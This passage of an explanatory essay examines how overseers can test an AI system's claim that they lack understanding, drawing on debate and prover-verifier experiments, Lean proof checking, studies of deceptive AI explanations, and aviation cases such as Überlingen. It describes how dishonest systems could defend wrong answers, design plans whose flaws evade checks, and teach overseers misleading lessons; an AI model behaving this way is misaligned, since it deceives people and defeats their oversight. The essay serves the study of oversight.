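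They also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each science question. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers, and 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defense. The difference could be due to chance. They tested only two strategies, so the low rates don't show how Haiku would do against a system that had learned to deceive it.

The evidence from people is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable. Dividing an argument into steps doesn't help much if people can't judge the steps consistently.

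### Training systems to write solutions that others can check

Developers can also train a system to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that training a model only to get grade-school math problems right can make its solutions harder to follow. They therefore trained a small model to predict whether a solution was correct, and larger models, called provers, to write solutions for it to judge. "Helpful" provers earned rewards for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and "sneaky" provers for incorrect solutions that fooled it. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, so the small model kept learning from the latest misleading solutions.

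The small models became harder to fool, and the helpful provers became more accurate. Although the provers had trained only against small models, people with limited time also got better at judging the helpful provers' solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky provers' solutions. A clear solution is therefore reassuring only if the overseer has reason to think the system learned to be helpful, since it may instead have learned to make wrong solutions look clear.

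Later work applies the check when the model is used rather than during training. Zhang and colleagues describe Self-Proving Models, which Amit and colleagues presented in 2025. These models learn to convince a fixed verification program that questions them about each answer. The program must not accept a wrong answer from any prover, even a deceptive one, while the model only has to convince it on most questions. If the model fails to convince the program, the user loses an answer that may have been right, but she isn't misled.

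### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Freivalds' test checks a matrix product that someone else has computed. Determining how fast the product can be computed is a much harder problem. The ordinary method takes about n³ operations to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n<sup>2.81</sup>, and by 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries.

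Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that their opinions came down to "a sense of how the world should be". Scott Aaronson, who studies the limits of computation, often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in 2. He recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he was skeptical because he saw no strong argument for it.

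In November 2026, an AI system at OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes at least ten times as many operations as it would if the exponent were 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains how the 111-page proof works. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and shows that this method could compress certain networks repeatedly until they were smaller than a separate result allows.

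People had already reproved half of the result. OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October, and several mathematicians soon found their own proofs that it works. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) is one account written for human readers. But this method doesn't rule out a better one, so people could still believe that the true exponent was 2 until the November proof.

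A specialist who objected to that proof because the exponent had to be 2 would have been wrong, though many colleagues would have agreed with him. The system could truthfully have said that he didn't understand. Aaronson expects it may take years to understand AI solutions like this one, but he assumes that proofs directly from OpenAI or Anthropic are correct unless he learns otherwise. He does so partly because the companies have repeatedly backed their results with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

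A Lean proof divides an argument into steps so basic that a small program, the kernel, can check each one mechanically. The idea, according to Quanta Magazine's newsletter on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, is to "remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". A confident tone or a remark about the reader's understanding has no effect on the kernel. The newsletter also reports that the AI company Axiom Math has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no person had fully understood. The company says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers in the process, all minor and correctable.

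Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat such a check. The website Go Check Yourself did this for the matrix result and reported the outcome in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). It rebuilt 257,771 lines of Lean code and ran them through two separate checking programs, which both accepted the proof. The audit found no unproved steps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

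Lean's kernel rarely accepts a bad proof, but an overseer who accepts only Lean proofs will turn away many correct results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came with a complete Lean proof. An overseer following this rule would have had to wait to accept the rest, but she would also have avoided the three papers that OpenAI soon withdrew because of a sign error, none of which had been formalized.

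### What people still have to confirm

A proof checker's kernel can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. Suppose an overseer asks for a program that sorts lists, and the system proves that its program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The proof is valid, but the statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A color-blind overseer faces the same problem when she tests whether the system can see a color difference and a scratch lets it pass.

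For the matrix exponent, this part takes little work. Maier read the file that states the theorem and found it short and readable. It lists the operations a method may use, counts each as one unit, requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly, and defines the exponent as the lowest achievable rate of growth. An expert can compare these definitions with the usual ones without reading the proof. A tool called Comparator can then check that the proof establishes exactly that statement.

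Maier found differences between the Lean version and the paper. The paper allows methods that use division, while the Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. This hardly matters for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite number systems, a method can avoid division without raising the exponent. The paper also gives a minimum number of operations for matrices of each size. The Lean proof doesn't cover that minimum, so someone who cites it can't rely on the kernel.

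A statement can also be true only because nothing fits its description. For example, "Every circuit that does this task needs at least a million parts" is true if no circuit can do the task, which could happen if someone made a mistake in the definition of a circuit. When Go Check Yourself formalized a related lower bound for circuits that check whether a list contains duplicates, it ruled out this possibility by also building a working circuit in Lean for lists of every relevant size.

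AI systems can help compare a formal statement with the original, but they miss some mistakes. *AI4SLT* (2026), on a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, describes three false statements that several rounds of AI review missed. The system kept failing to prove them and suggested ever larger changes to the proofs, until a person found counterexamples. *AI4SLT* (2026) therefore recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. A false statement has no proof, so the repeated failures were a sign that something was wrong. If a statement is true but isn't the one people wanted, the proof succeeds, and there is no failure to reveal the mistake.

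*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a more careful way to use AI for this comparison. One model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and the system compares this translation with the original theorem to find missing parts and extra assumptions. Before the comparison, a program removes the comments from the Lean code, because a comment can describe the intended meaning even when the code means something else. The system also compares the code directly with the original theorem.

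*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) argues that once AI can easily produce working Lean code, the bottleneck is finding out whether the code captures the intended mathematics. *ProofVMM* (2026) summarizes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's criteria for accepting a major Lean proof, which include a match with a trusted version of the statement and an independent check by a kernel. Famous problems have a trusted version, but somebody has to write one for a new problem. If an overseer asks for a proof that a program is safe, most of the difficulty may lie in defining "safe".

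An overseer who accepts a proof without understanding it may also miss what else it shows. The 9/4 proof contains a result about finding duplicates in a list that bears on a problem open since the 1970s. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI had noticed this until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it will fund workshops and conferences to help people understand major results produced by AI.

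### Questions that offer no such checks

Most questions people ask AI systems aren't mathematical. Zhang and colleagues say that their guarantees don't cover contested judgments, creative work or questions for which the evidence is unavailable. Checking a claim against a source also doesn't show that the source is correct.

An overseer can't check a forecast until its date arrives, and even then one result is weak evidence. Suppose a system gives each of many unrelated events a 70% chance, while the overseer thinks 50% is right, and the system says she doesn't understand the subject. Each event that happens multiplies the odds that the system is right rather than the overseer by 1.4 (0.7 ÷ 0.5), and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.6 (0.3 ÷ 0.5). If the system is right, it will take about 36 events to multiply those odds by 20. That may be quick for forecasts of tomorrow's weather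 in 36 cities, but an overseer who wants to know whether a war will start next year has to decide whether to trust the system long before she has such a record.

An overseer can usually check some parts of a plan. If a system proposes putting a fish tank on an antique cabinet, the cabinet's owner can look up the tank's weight and test how much the cabinet holds. But she can't list everything that might go wrong, whereas the organizer could list all 100 requirements for the schedule. If nobody thinks of water stains, the plan can pass every check on her list and still ruin the cabinet. A dishonest system could also design a plan whose flaws lie outside the checks it expects her to make. Passing her checks is some evidence for the plan, but she can't put an upper limit on the chance that a bad plan would pass.

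With value judgments, an overseer may not be able to say what would count as a mistake. Suppose a town has to choose between keeping its old theater and selling it to pay for a clinic. A council member can check the sale price and the number of patients the clinic would treat. If she still prefers the theater, and the system tells her that she doesn't understand how much more the clinic matters, no measurement would show which of them is right. The system might point out that she voted last year to sell a library for the same reason. That would show that her two positions conflict, but she could reasonably conclude that she was wrong about the library.

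## Testing whether the overseer understands

A system's claim that its overseer lacks understanding is about the overseer, so people can test it by checking what she understands, even when nobody can check the system's answer. Similarly, a town council can find out whether a member who prefers a theater to a clinic has understood the case for the clinic, although it can't measure which matters more.

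### Four tests and what each detects

The simplest test, which catches misreadings, is for the overseer to restate the system's argument in her own words until the system confirms she has it right. The judge in the floating-ice puzzle might say, "You think the level stays the same because ice hardly changes size when it melts." Her honest adviser can reply that the ice does shrink, and that the meltwater exactly fills the space the cube took up below the surface.

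A dishonest system could reject every restatement, so someone else should compare the overseer's version with the transcript. The system should also have to restate the overseer's objections. If a household robot restates its owner's objection to putting the fish tank on the cabinet as a worry about the weight, she can tell it that she meant the water stains.

A judge may be able to repeat "a floating object displaces its own weight" without being able to use it, and asking her to predict a case she hasn't seen reveals this. Suppose the ice cube contains a frozen pebble instead of a bubble. The ice weighs 90 grams, and the pebble weighs 5 grams and takes up 2 cubic centimeters. While the cube floats, it displaces 95 cubic centimeters of water. After it melts, the meltwater takes up 90 cubic centimeters and the sunken pebble takes up 2, for a total of 92, so the water level falls. A judge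 who has only memorized the answer to the original puzzle will say that the level stays the same, and so will one who thinks about how much room things take up, because the pebble is as big as before.

There are three possible answers, so a guess is right a third of the time and one case isn't enough. When the ice melts, the water level falls if the ice held a pebble, stays the same if it held a piece of cork, and rises slightly if it was plain ice floating in salt water. A person who guesses will get all three right 1 time in 27. If people who understand buoyancy get all three right 80% of the time, a perfect score is about 22 times as likely if she understands it as if she is guessing.

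It also helps to ask the judge what the adviser's argument implies, separately from what she thinks will happen. If a dishonest adviser argues that escaping air makes the ice sink lower and the water rise, a judge who has followed the argument will say it implies that a bigger bubble makes the water rise more. Her answer shows that she understands the argument, even though a test with ice in a glass of water would show that it is wrong.

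Asking an overseer to find a planted error tests how well she can criticize an argument. Someone takes a correct calculation and changes one step, for example by writing that a cube with 90 grams of ice and a 20-cubic-centimeter bubble displaces 110 cubic centimeters of water. An overseer who thinks the bubble pushes water aside will miss the error. The test should also include some unaltered arguments, because an overseer who objects to everything would find every error.

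An overseer's scores on test arguments, some with planted errors, show how much weight her verdicts deserve. Suppose she objects to nine in ten flawed arguments and one in ten sound ones. Her objection is nine times as likely when the system's argument is flawed as when it is sound, whatever the system says about her understanding. If she objects to only three in ten flawed arguments and two in ten sound ones, the ratio is 1.5. These figures probably overstate her ability, since planted errors can be easier to find than the flaw in an argument built to hide it.

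The last test shows whether teaching fixes the overseer's lack of understanding and whether that lack caused the disagreement. The overseer writes down her answer to the disputed question, then tries some variants of the question. If she gets the variants wrong, she has a lesson, tries new variants, and answers the disputed question again.

| Variants before the lesson | Variants after it | Her answer to the disputed question | What this suggests |
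|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No lesson needed | Disagrees with the system | She already understood, and the claim was false |
| Wrong | Right | Now agrees | Her misunderstanding probably caused the disagreement |
| Wrong | Right | Still disagrees | She had misunderstood something, but that wasn't why she disagreed |
| Wrong | Wrong | Either | She doesn't understand, and this lesson didn't help |

In the third row, correcting a specific error doesn't change the overseer's answer. In the fourth row, the system is right that the overseer lacks understanding, but it may still be wrong about the water.

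### The feeling of understanding

All this takes time, and an overseer may feel sure that she understands without it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 how unreliable this feeling is. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure. People rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as how a zipper works. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

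Their ratings fell, by about half a standard deviation in two of the studies. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for movie plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One reason may be that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes a similar mistake in physics, where people assume that understanding what they can observe means understanding the mechanism behind it. For example, a judge who has watched many ice cubes melt may feel that she knows why they melt.

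Training in a field doesn't necessarily help people judge how well they understand it. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not how well they could explain everyday topics. A specialist who oversees a system in her own field therefore shouldn't skip the tests.

In a newer set of experiments, trying to explain one thing made people less sure that they understood other things. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings also fell for the devices they hadn't explained. People often give lower ratings the second time anyway, so two further experiments added a comparison group that copied out a text instead of explaining anything, and these found the same effect.

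A dishonest system could weaken a judge's confidence in a sound observation by asking her to explain something difficult. If she struggles to explain buoyancy, she may also lose confidence in her observation that a brimming glass of ice water doesn't overflow. In earlier work that Meyers and colleagues describe, people who had failed to explain something revised their opinions on economic issues more when they heard what economists thought than when they heard what the public thought, even if they had been trying to explain how a helicopter takes off. It may be wise to listen to economists about economics, but being unable to explain how a helicopter takes off isn't a reason to do so. An overseer who takes a test should look at which answers she got wrong and pay little attention to how ignorant it made her feel.

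### Explanations that make people accept wrong answers

A system that says "you don't understand" will often offer to explain. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when the explanation is wrong in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. Each group of 16 workers got a different kind of help. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which judged 78% of the claims correctly.

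The table shows how often people judged correctly, depending on whether GPT-3.5's explanation of the claim reached the right verdict. People in the first, second and fourth groups didn't see that explanation.

| What people saw with the claim | Claims it explained correctly | Claims it explained wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| The explanation | 87% | 35% |
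| AI arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |

A wrong explanation left people worse off than no help. They agreed with 87% of the right explanations and 65% of the wrong ones, so their agreement was only weak evidence that an explanation was right (a likelihood ratio of about 1.3). They also spent about as long on the wrong ones, which suggests they noticed nothing odd.

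Some of this effect could come from the AI's verdict instead of its reasons. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. In the experiment, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and could revise their ratings after seeing feedback from an AI. About half saw only a verdict, "true" or "false", and the rest also saw reasons written by GPT-3. Some of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

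In an earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), calling a false headline true raised people's belief in it by 0.71 points, and a misleading explanation added another 0.32. Calling a true headline false lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a misleading explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were no better protected, and misleading explanations of false headlines convinced them slightly more. Explanations whose reasons didn't support the verdict were less convincing, so checking whether the conclusion follows from the reasons gives some protection.

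The earlier version also tested trivia, and its sample item treats it as true that an airplane's black box is black. Flight recorders are orange, so the "deceptive" explanation in that example was correct. The figures above come from the headlines.

The most recent experiment of this kind used problems that people couldn't solve themselves, which is closer to an overseer's position. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from an AI that was right half the time. People who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 74% of the right ones and 58% of the wrong ones. Those who saw arguments for and against it accepted 68% and 47%.

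Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this, because those explanations increased acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations could be due to chance.

In 83% of cases, people said that the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, a higher share than for any other kind. But a different model had written those explanations afterward. People found the text that the AI produced while working on the problem helpful only 57% of the time. One can calculate from the published figures that they found it helpful for about 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. Feeling helped therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 as evidence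 that the answer was right.

Feeling better informed can also make people trust a system more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding by about half a standard deviation, and people who felt they understood more also trusted the AI more. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. They rated the AI as more informative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. Later corrections reversed the change in their beliefs.

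Prediction tests can reveal gaps in understanding that these ratings miss. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had read explanations of an AI system felt they understood it, but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

### A method for decisions about frontier AI

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed using such tests on the people who decide whether to deploy an AI system, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). These people often rely on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but AI can now help produce a coherent one without anyone understanding it.

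Under the proposed method, the decision-maker demonstrates five capabilities:

- reason: trace why the main conclusions follow from the evidence
- explain: put the argument in her own words
- predict: say what would happen to the argument if something changed
- challenge: find weaknesses in it
- revise: say how it would have to change to support the decision

She does this for the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the choice of that decision over another.

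The overseer must meet a set standard to pass each test. In one, she explains the system to a colleague, who must then be able to restate its hazards correctly. In another, an expert prepares six changes to the system and keeps them hidden until the test. The overseer writes down what each change would do, and at least five of her six predictions must be correct or well reasoned. In a third, she must find every error planted in an analysis without knowing how many there are.

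The overseer then lists what she doesn't understand, noting how well she understands each item and whether her decision depends on it. She can leave a gap alone if her decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, she must resolve it, defer to someone else and state why she is entitled to, or not make the decision.

Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its products. The decision depended on how well the human and automated checks on the agent's code worked, but the decision-maker knew only what role those checks played in the argument. The decision-maker also knew little about the AI model's internal architecture, but the decision didn't depend on that. In a separate note about remaining unease, the decision-maker warned that a good argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

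The register gives an overseer a good reply to an incomprehension claim. She can agree with the claim, then ask whether her decision depends on what she doesn't understand. The owner of the antique cabinet doesn't need to understand buoyancy to keep a fish tank off it. If the overseer's decision does depend on the gap, she needs a reason beyond the system's claim to defer to its answer, such as its record on similar questions.

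The trial lasted 12 weeks, and the team never ran the tests it devised. Nobody yet knows whether the tests are practical, or whether people who pass them make better decisions. Some of the tests would let the decision-maker grade her own answers, which seems unwise because people judge their own understanding badly. The trial was still useful in other ways. Writing the statements made team members admit to gaps in an argument they had helped to build, and the company changed its decision to deploy the agent, choosing to pay for more safeguards and evidence first.

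Barrett and colleagues leave open how long a chain of deference can be. A chief executive might rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. If the engineers rely on an AI's explanation, everyone in the chain could have a stated reason for deferring even though no person understands the system.

### Whether enough explanation always works

An overseer who keeps failing the tests may need better lessons, or she may never understand. In the comments on Google DeepMind's summary of its safety work, a proponent of debate and a critic disagreed about how likely it is that a judge could never understand. The proponent accepted that debate can work at every level of ability only if a judge can eventually understand any concept the debaters use. But they didn't expect a judge to encounter concepts she couldn't understand even with unlimited time and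 explanation. They also wanted to keep the gap between overseer and system small by using each generation of trusted systems to help oversee a slightly stronger one.

The critic replied that some people already can't understand others' concepts, so the problem must be worse with AI. The proponent answered that people who disagree get far less time and explanation than the argument allows for.

Everyday failures to understand don't refute the proponent's claim, since nobody has had unlimited lessons. But this also makes the claim hard to test and of little use to an overseer who has to decide soon.

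The overseer and the system may also mean different things by "understanding." With enough time and paper, a person can carry out any computation one step at a time, and in that sense can follow any argument. A clerk could check a Lean proof by hand this way and still be unable to predict anything from it. Debate requires something closer to this step-by-step checking, because the judge only has to rule on the point the debaters finally reach. Passing a prediction test requires grasping the concepts themselves, and some of what experts know is hard to explain step by step.

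Keeping the gap between the overseer and the system small has difficulties too. Another commenter suggested making a series of slightly weaker overseers by adding noise to a strong model's internal activity. The critic expected some aspects of a model to change abruptly even when its overall ability changes only slightly, so a small step could still leave a large gap on particular questions.

An overseer can take a new test after each lesson, so she doesn't have to settle this dispute. If her score on the ice variants rises from three in ten to five and then to eight, another lesson is probably worth the time. If she is still guessing after several lessons from different teachers, she should treat the gap as permanent for this decision, and either find a good reason to defer or decline to decide.

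### Who chooses the lessons

A system that teaches its overseer also chooses what she learns. Suppose the dishonest adviser teaches the judge that trapped air holds the ice up and that the water rises when the air escapes. It then gives her exercises with a bigger bubble and with two bubbles. She answers "it rises" each time, and the adviser says she now understands. By the adviser's marking, her results match the second row of the table, in which a misunderstanding caused the disagreement, but the lesson has only taught her to agree with a false answer.

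Test questions from an independent source would expose this. For the bubble question, checking a physics textbook or watching bubbles in a glass of water leads to a different answer.

It is harder to catch a system that teaches only true things and leaves something out. Suppose the ice is floating in salt water, and the judge rightly says that the level will rise as it melts. An adviser could teach her thoroughly about displacement, using only fresh-water examples, until she agrees that the level stays the same. She would then also pass a textbook's exercises on fresh water. The test writer therefore needs to see the disputed question and vary anything that might matter across the test cases, such as the liquid.

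Some of the teaching should also come from sources other than the system. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, people who read only the Wikipedia passages did better than those who also read its explanation. The groups were small, so the exact differences are uncertain, but they suggest that an overseer should study an outside source and write down her answer before she hears the system's lesson. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation.

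When a system has just written a plan, outside teachers can supply only the background needed to understand it, and a model from another company may share the system's misconceptions. But test questions don't have to be as hard as the dispute, as long as someone can find the answers without asking the system. If a system tells a programmer that she doesn't understand its code, a colleague can pick ten small inputs, have her write down what the code will do with each, and then run the code to check her predictions.

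## What pilots and doctors do when a machine contradicts them

A pilot who disagrees with a collision warning may have half a minute to test her own understanding, while a programmer who disagrees with a system about its code can spend an afternoon on it. Pilots and doctors have been overruling machines for decades, and investigators have often been able to work out afterward whether the person or the machine was right.

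### What the pilot can't see

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in airliners detects nearby aircraft and recommends how to avoid them. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), a guide from the airlines' trade association IATA and Europe's air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, describes how it works. TCAS queries the transponders of surrounding aircraft by radio and calculates whether any might come too close. If one might, it first announces "Traffic, traffic" so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. Pilots should start responding within five seconds.

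If both aircraft have TCAS, the two devices coordinate over a data link so one crew gets an upward advisory and the other a downward one. The devices recalculate every second and can strengthen or reverse an advisory if an aircraft moves unexpectedly.

The collision-avoidance system has better information about the two aircraft's altitudes than anyone else involved. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin* (2002), controllers' radar displays at the time updated every 4 to 10 seconds, and the altitude they showed for a climbing or descending aircraft could be wrong by 500 feet. A pilot looking out of the window has trouble judging how far away another aircraft is and whether it is higher or lower. The pilot may also be watching the wrong aircraft, and can't see what the other crew is about to do.

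A pilot who disagrees with TCAS usually lacks information that it has. Its reasoning is simple enough that he could follow it if he had the data and a few minutes. But TCAS lacks information too. It doesn't detect aircraft without a working transponder, and its calculations leave out the pilots' intentions and their instructions from air traffic control. If a crew is climbing fast and intends to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft, TCAS may issue an advisory even though everyone is doing what they should.

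### The collision at Überlingen

On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at the same altitude over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at right angles. According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, flight recorders and air traffic control tapes revealed that a controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly, and they began to do so. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, then issued a "climb" advisory to the Tupolev and a "descend" advisory to the Boeing.

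In the Tupolev's cockpit, one crew member said that TCAS was calling for a climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction a few seconds later, which may have confirmed their decision. The crew kept descending even after TCAS called for a faster climb. The Boeing's crew had immediately followed their own TCAS advisory to descend, so both aircraft were going down. They collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board, according to the official German report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

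The controller's plan would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev's crew had two contradictory instructions, and only the one from TCAS was coordinated with what the Boeing was about to do.

The rules were partly to blame. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators found the international rules on responding to TCAS ambiguous, and that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The investigators also criticized the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide for its controller training and safety management.

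Guidance from IATA and EUROCONTROL now explicitly requires pilots to follow an advisory even if it contradicts a controller. A controller who learns of an advisory should stop giving that aircraft instructions until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Pilots may disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and they should give priority to warnings of a stall, wind shear or ground proximity.

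This rule decides in advance a question that a crew can't resolve in 20 seconds. It is based on evidence of how TCAS performs, including an estimate by IATA and EUROCONTROL that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five.

*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), tells pilots who decide against following an advisory never to maneuver in the opposite direction. Two incidents in the 2002 bulletin show why. In each, a Boeing 737 at its maximum certified altitude was flying toward another aircraft at the same height when TCAS told the pilot to climb. One pilot managed to climb about 100 feet, which added to the separation because the other aircraft was descending in response to its own advisory. The other pilot decided he couldn't climb and descended instead, toward an aircraft that was also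 descending.

The second pilot had a plausible reason not to climb, but it didn't justify descending. An overseer can make the same mistake if she finds a flaw in a system's recommendation and then does the opposite, because the flaw shows only that she shouldn't act on the recommendation as it stands.

### What the radar recorded

Pilots often don't follow TCAS advisories, though how often depends on the measure used. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) examined a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. For each advisory that lasted at least eight seconds, it compared the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds in with the speed the advisory required. Crews had followed 38% of these advisories correctly. In 34% of cases, the aircraft was moving in the opposite vertical direction to the one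 required.

It would be easy to conclude that a third of crews defy TCAS. In a later edition, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, added a second method that gives a very different picture. (An RA is a resolution advisory.)

Most advisories tell a crew to level off, often while the aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Suppose it is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute. The international standard allows the pilot five seconds to react, then calls for the vertical speed to change by about 480 feet per minute every second. A pilot who meets the standard exactly will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds. The original method, Method A, doesn't count this as following the advisory. Method B does, because the pilot has done as much as the standard calls for in that time.

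*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, gives the results of both methods for 1,176 advisories. The 12-second figures leave out advisories that ended sooner.

| Method and time after the advisory | Followed correctly | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, 8 seconds | 38% | 34% |
| Method A, 12 seconds | 55% | 17% |
| Method B, 8 seconds | 55% | 1% |
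| Method B, 12 seconds | 54% | 1% |

Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A may count too many responses as opposite, though they would need data recorded on board to be sure. IATA now recommends Method B. So most of the crews in the 34% seem to have been slow to level off, and very few seem to have done the reverse of the TCAS instruction.

Compliance was still poor. When TCAS called for a climb or a descent, only about a quarter of responses at eight seconds were correct under Method A, and just under a third under Method B. Another 31% under Method B were in the right direction but too weak. In the closest encounters with a "descend" advisory, the aircraft passed an average of 393 feet apart vertically when the crew followed it and 250 feet when the crew didn't respond. These averages come from only five and nine cases, respectively.

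Radar shows what an aircraft did but not what its crew was thinking, and the study didn't examine why pilots failed to comply.

### Why pilots disregard an advisory

EUROCONTROL had already asked pilots why crews sometimes don't follow advisories. Its *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) describes a survey of 3,800 pilots, of whom 1,387 had received an advisory in the previous five years. From their answers, EUROCONTROL estimated that crews don't follow about 11% of advisories. This is much lower than the radar figures, perhaps because pilots who responded late or weakly thought they had complied.

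The most common reason, in 45% of these cases, was that the pilots had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, the advisory ended before the crew could respond in another 15%, and the aircraft was close to the ground in 11%. EUROCONTROL thinks the pilots might have had a legitimate reason in about 38% of the cases, such as being close to the ground, but it doesn't accept seeing the other aircraft as one.

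Pilots naturally trust what they can see. In one incident from the 2002 bulletin, controllers mistakenly assigned a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 to the same altitude. The 747's pilot took an instruction to the DC-10 as his own and began to descend. His TCAS advisory was to climb, but he could see the DC-10 and kept descending, as his airline's procedures then allowed. The DC-10 was also descending, following its own TCAS advisory. At the last second the 747's pilot made a violent maneuver that injured passengers and flight attendants, and the 747 reportedly passed 10 meters below the other aircraft.

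In another case, the captain misunderstood a TCAS advisory. A Boeing 777 was descending toward 4,000 feet while a small jet below it was climbing, and TCAS advised the 777 to keep descending. The captain thought this would bring the aircraft closer together, so the crew leveled off at 4,000 feet. But the small jet was climbing at about 3,300 feet per minute, and following the advisory would have taken the 777 underneath it. The two passed about half a nautical mile apart, with 100 to 200 feet between them vertically.

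If TCAS could have told the crew that they lacked understanding, the claim would have been true and would have explained the disagreement. But TCAS could only issue an instruction to descend faster, with no explanation of why descending was safe. The crew had to learn that beforehand, and EUROCONTROL lists lack of TCAS training among the reasons for the captain's decision. In the survey, pilots' training covered advisories that cross another aircraft's altitude only about 30% of the time.

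### When the crew misreads the machine

People can also misunderstand a machine's instructions or actions. An earlier version of TCAS used the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots climbed or descended faster. This was the most common advisory, making up as many as two thirds of the total. The designers replaced it with "Level off, level off" and simplified the maneuver, rather than leaving airlines to teach pilots what the old phrase meant.

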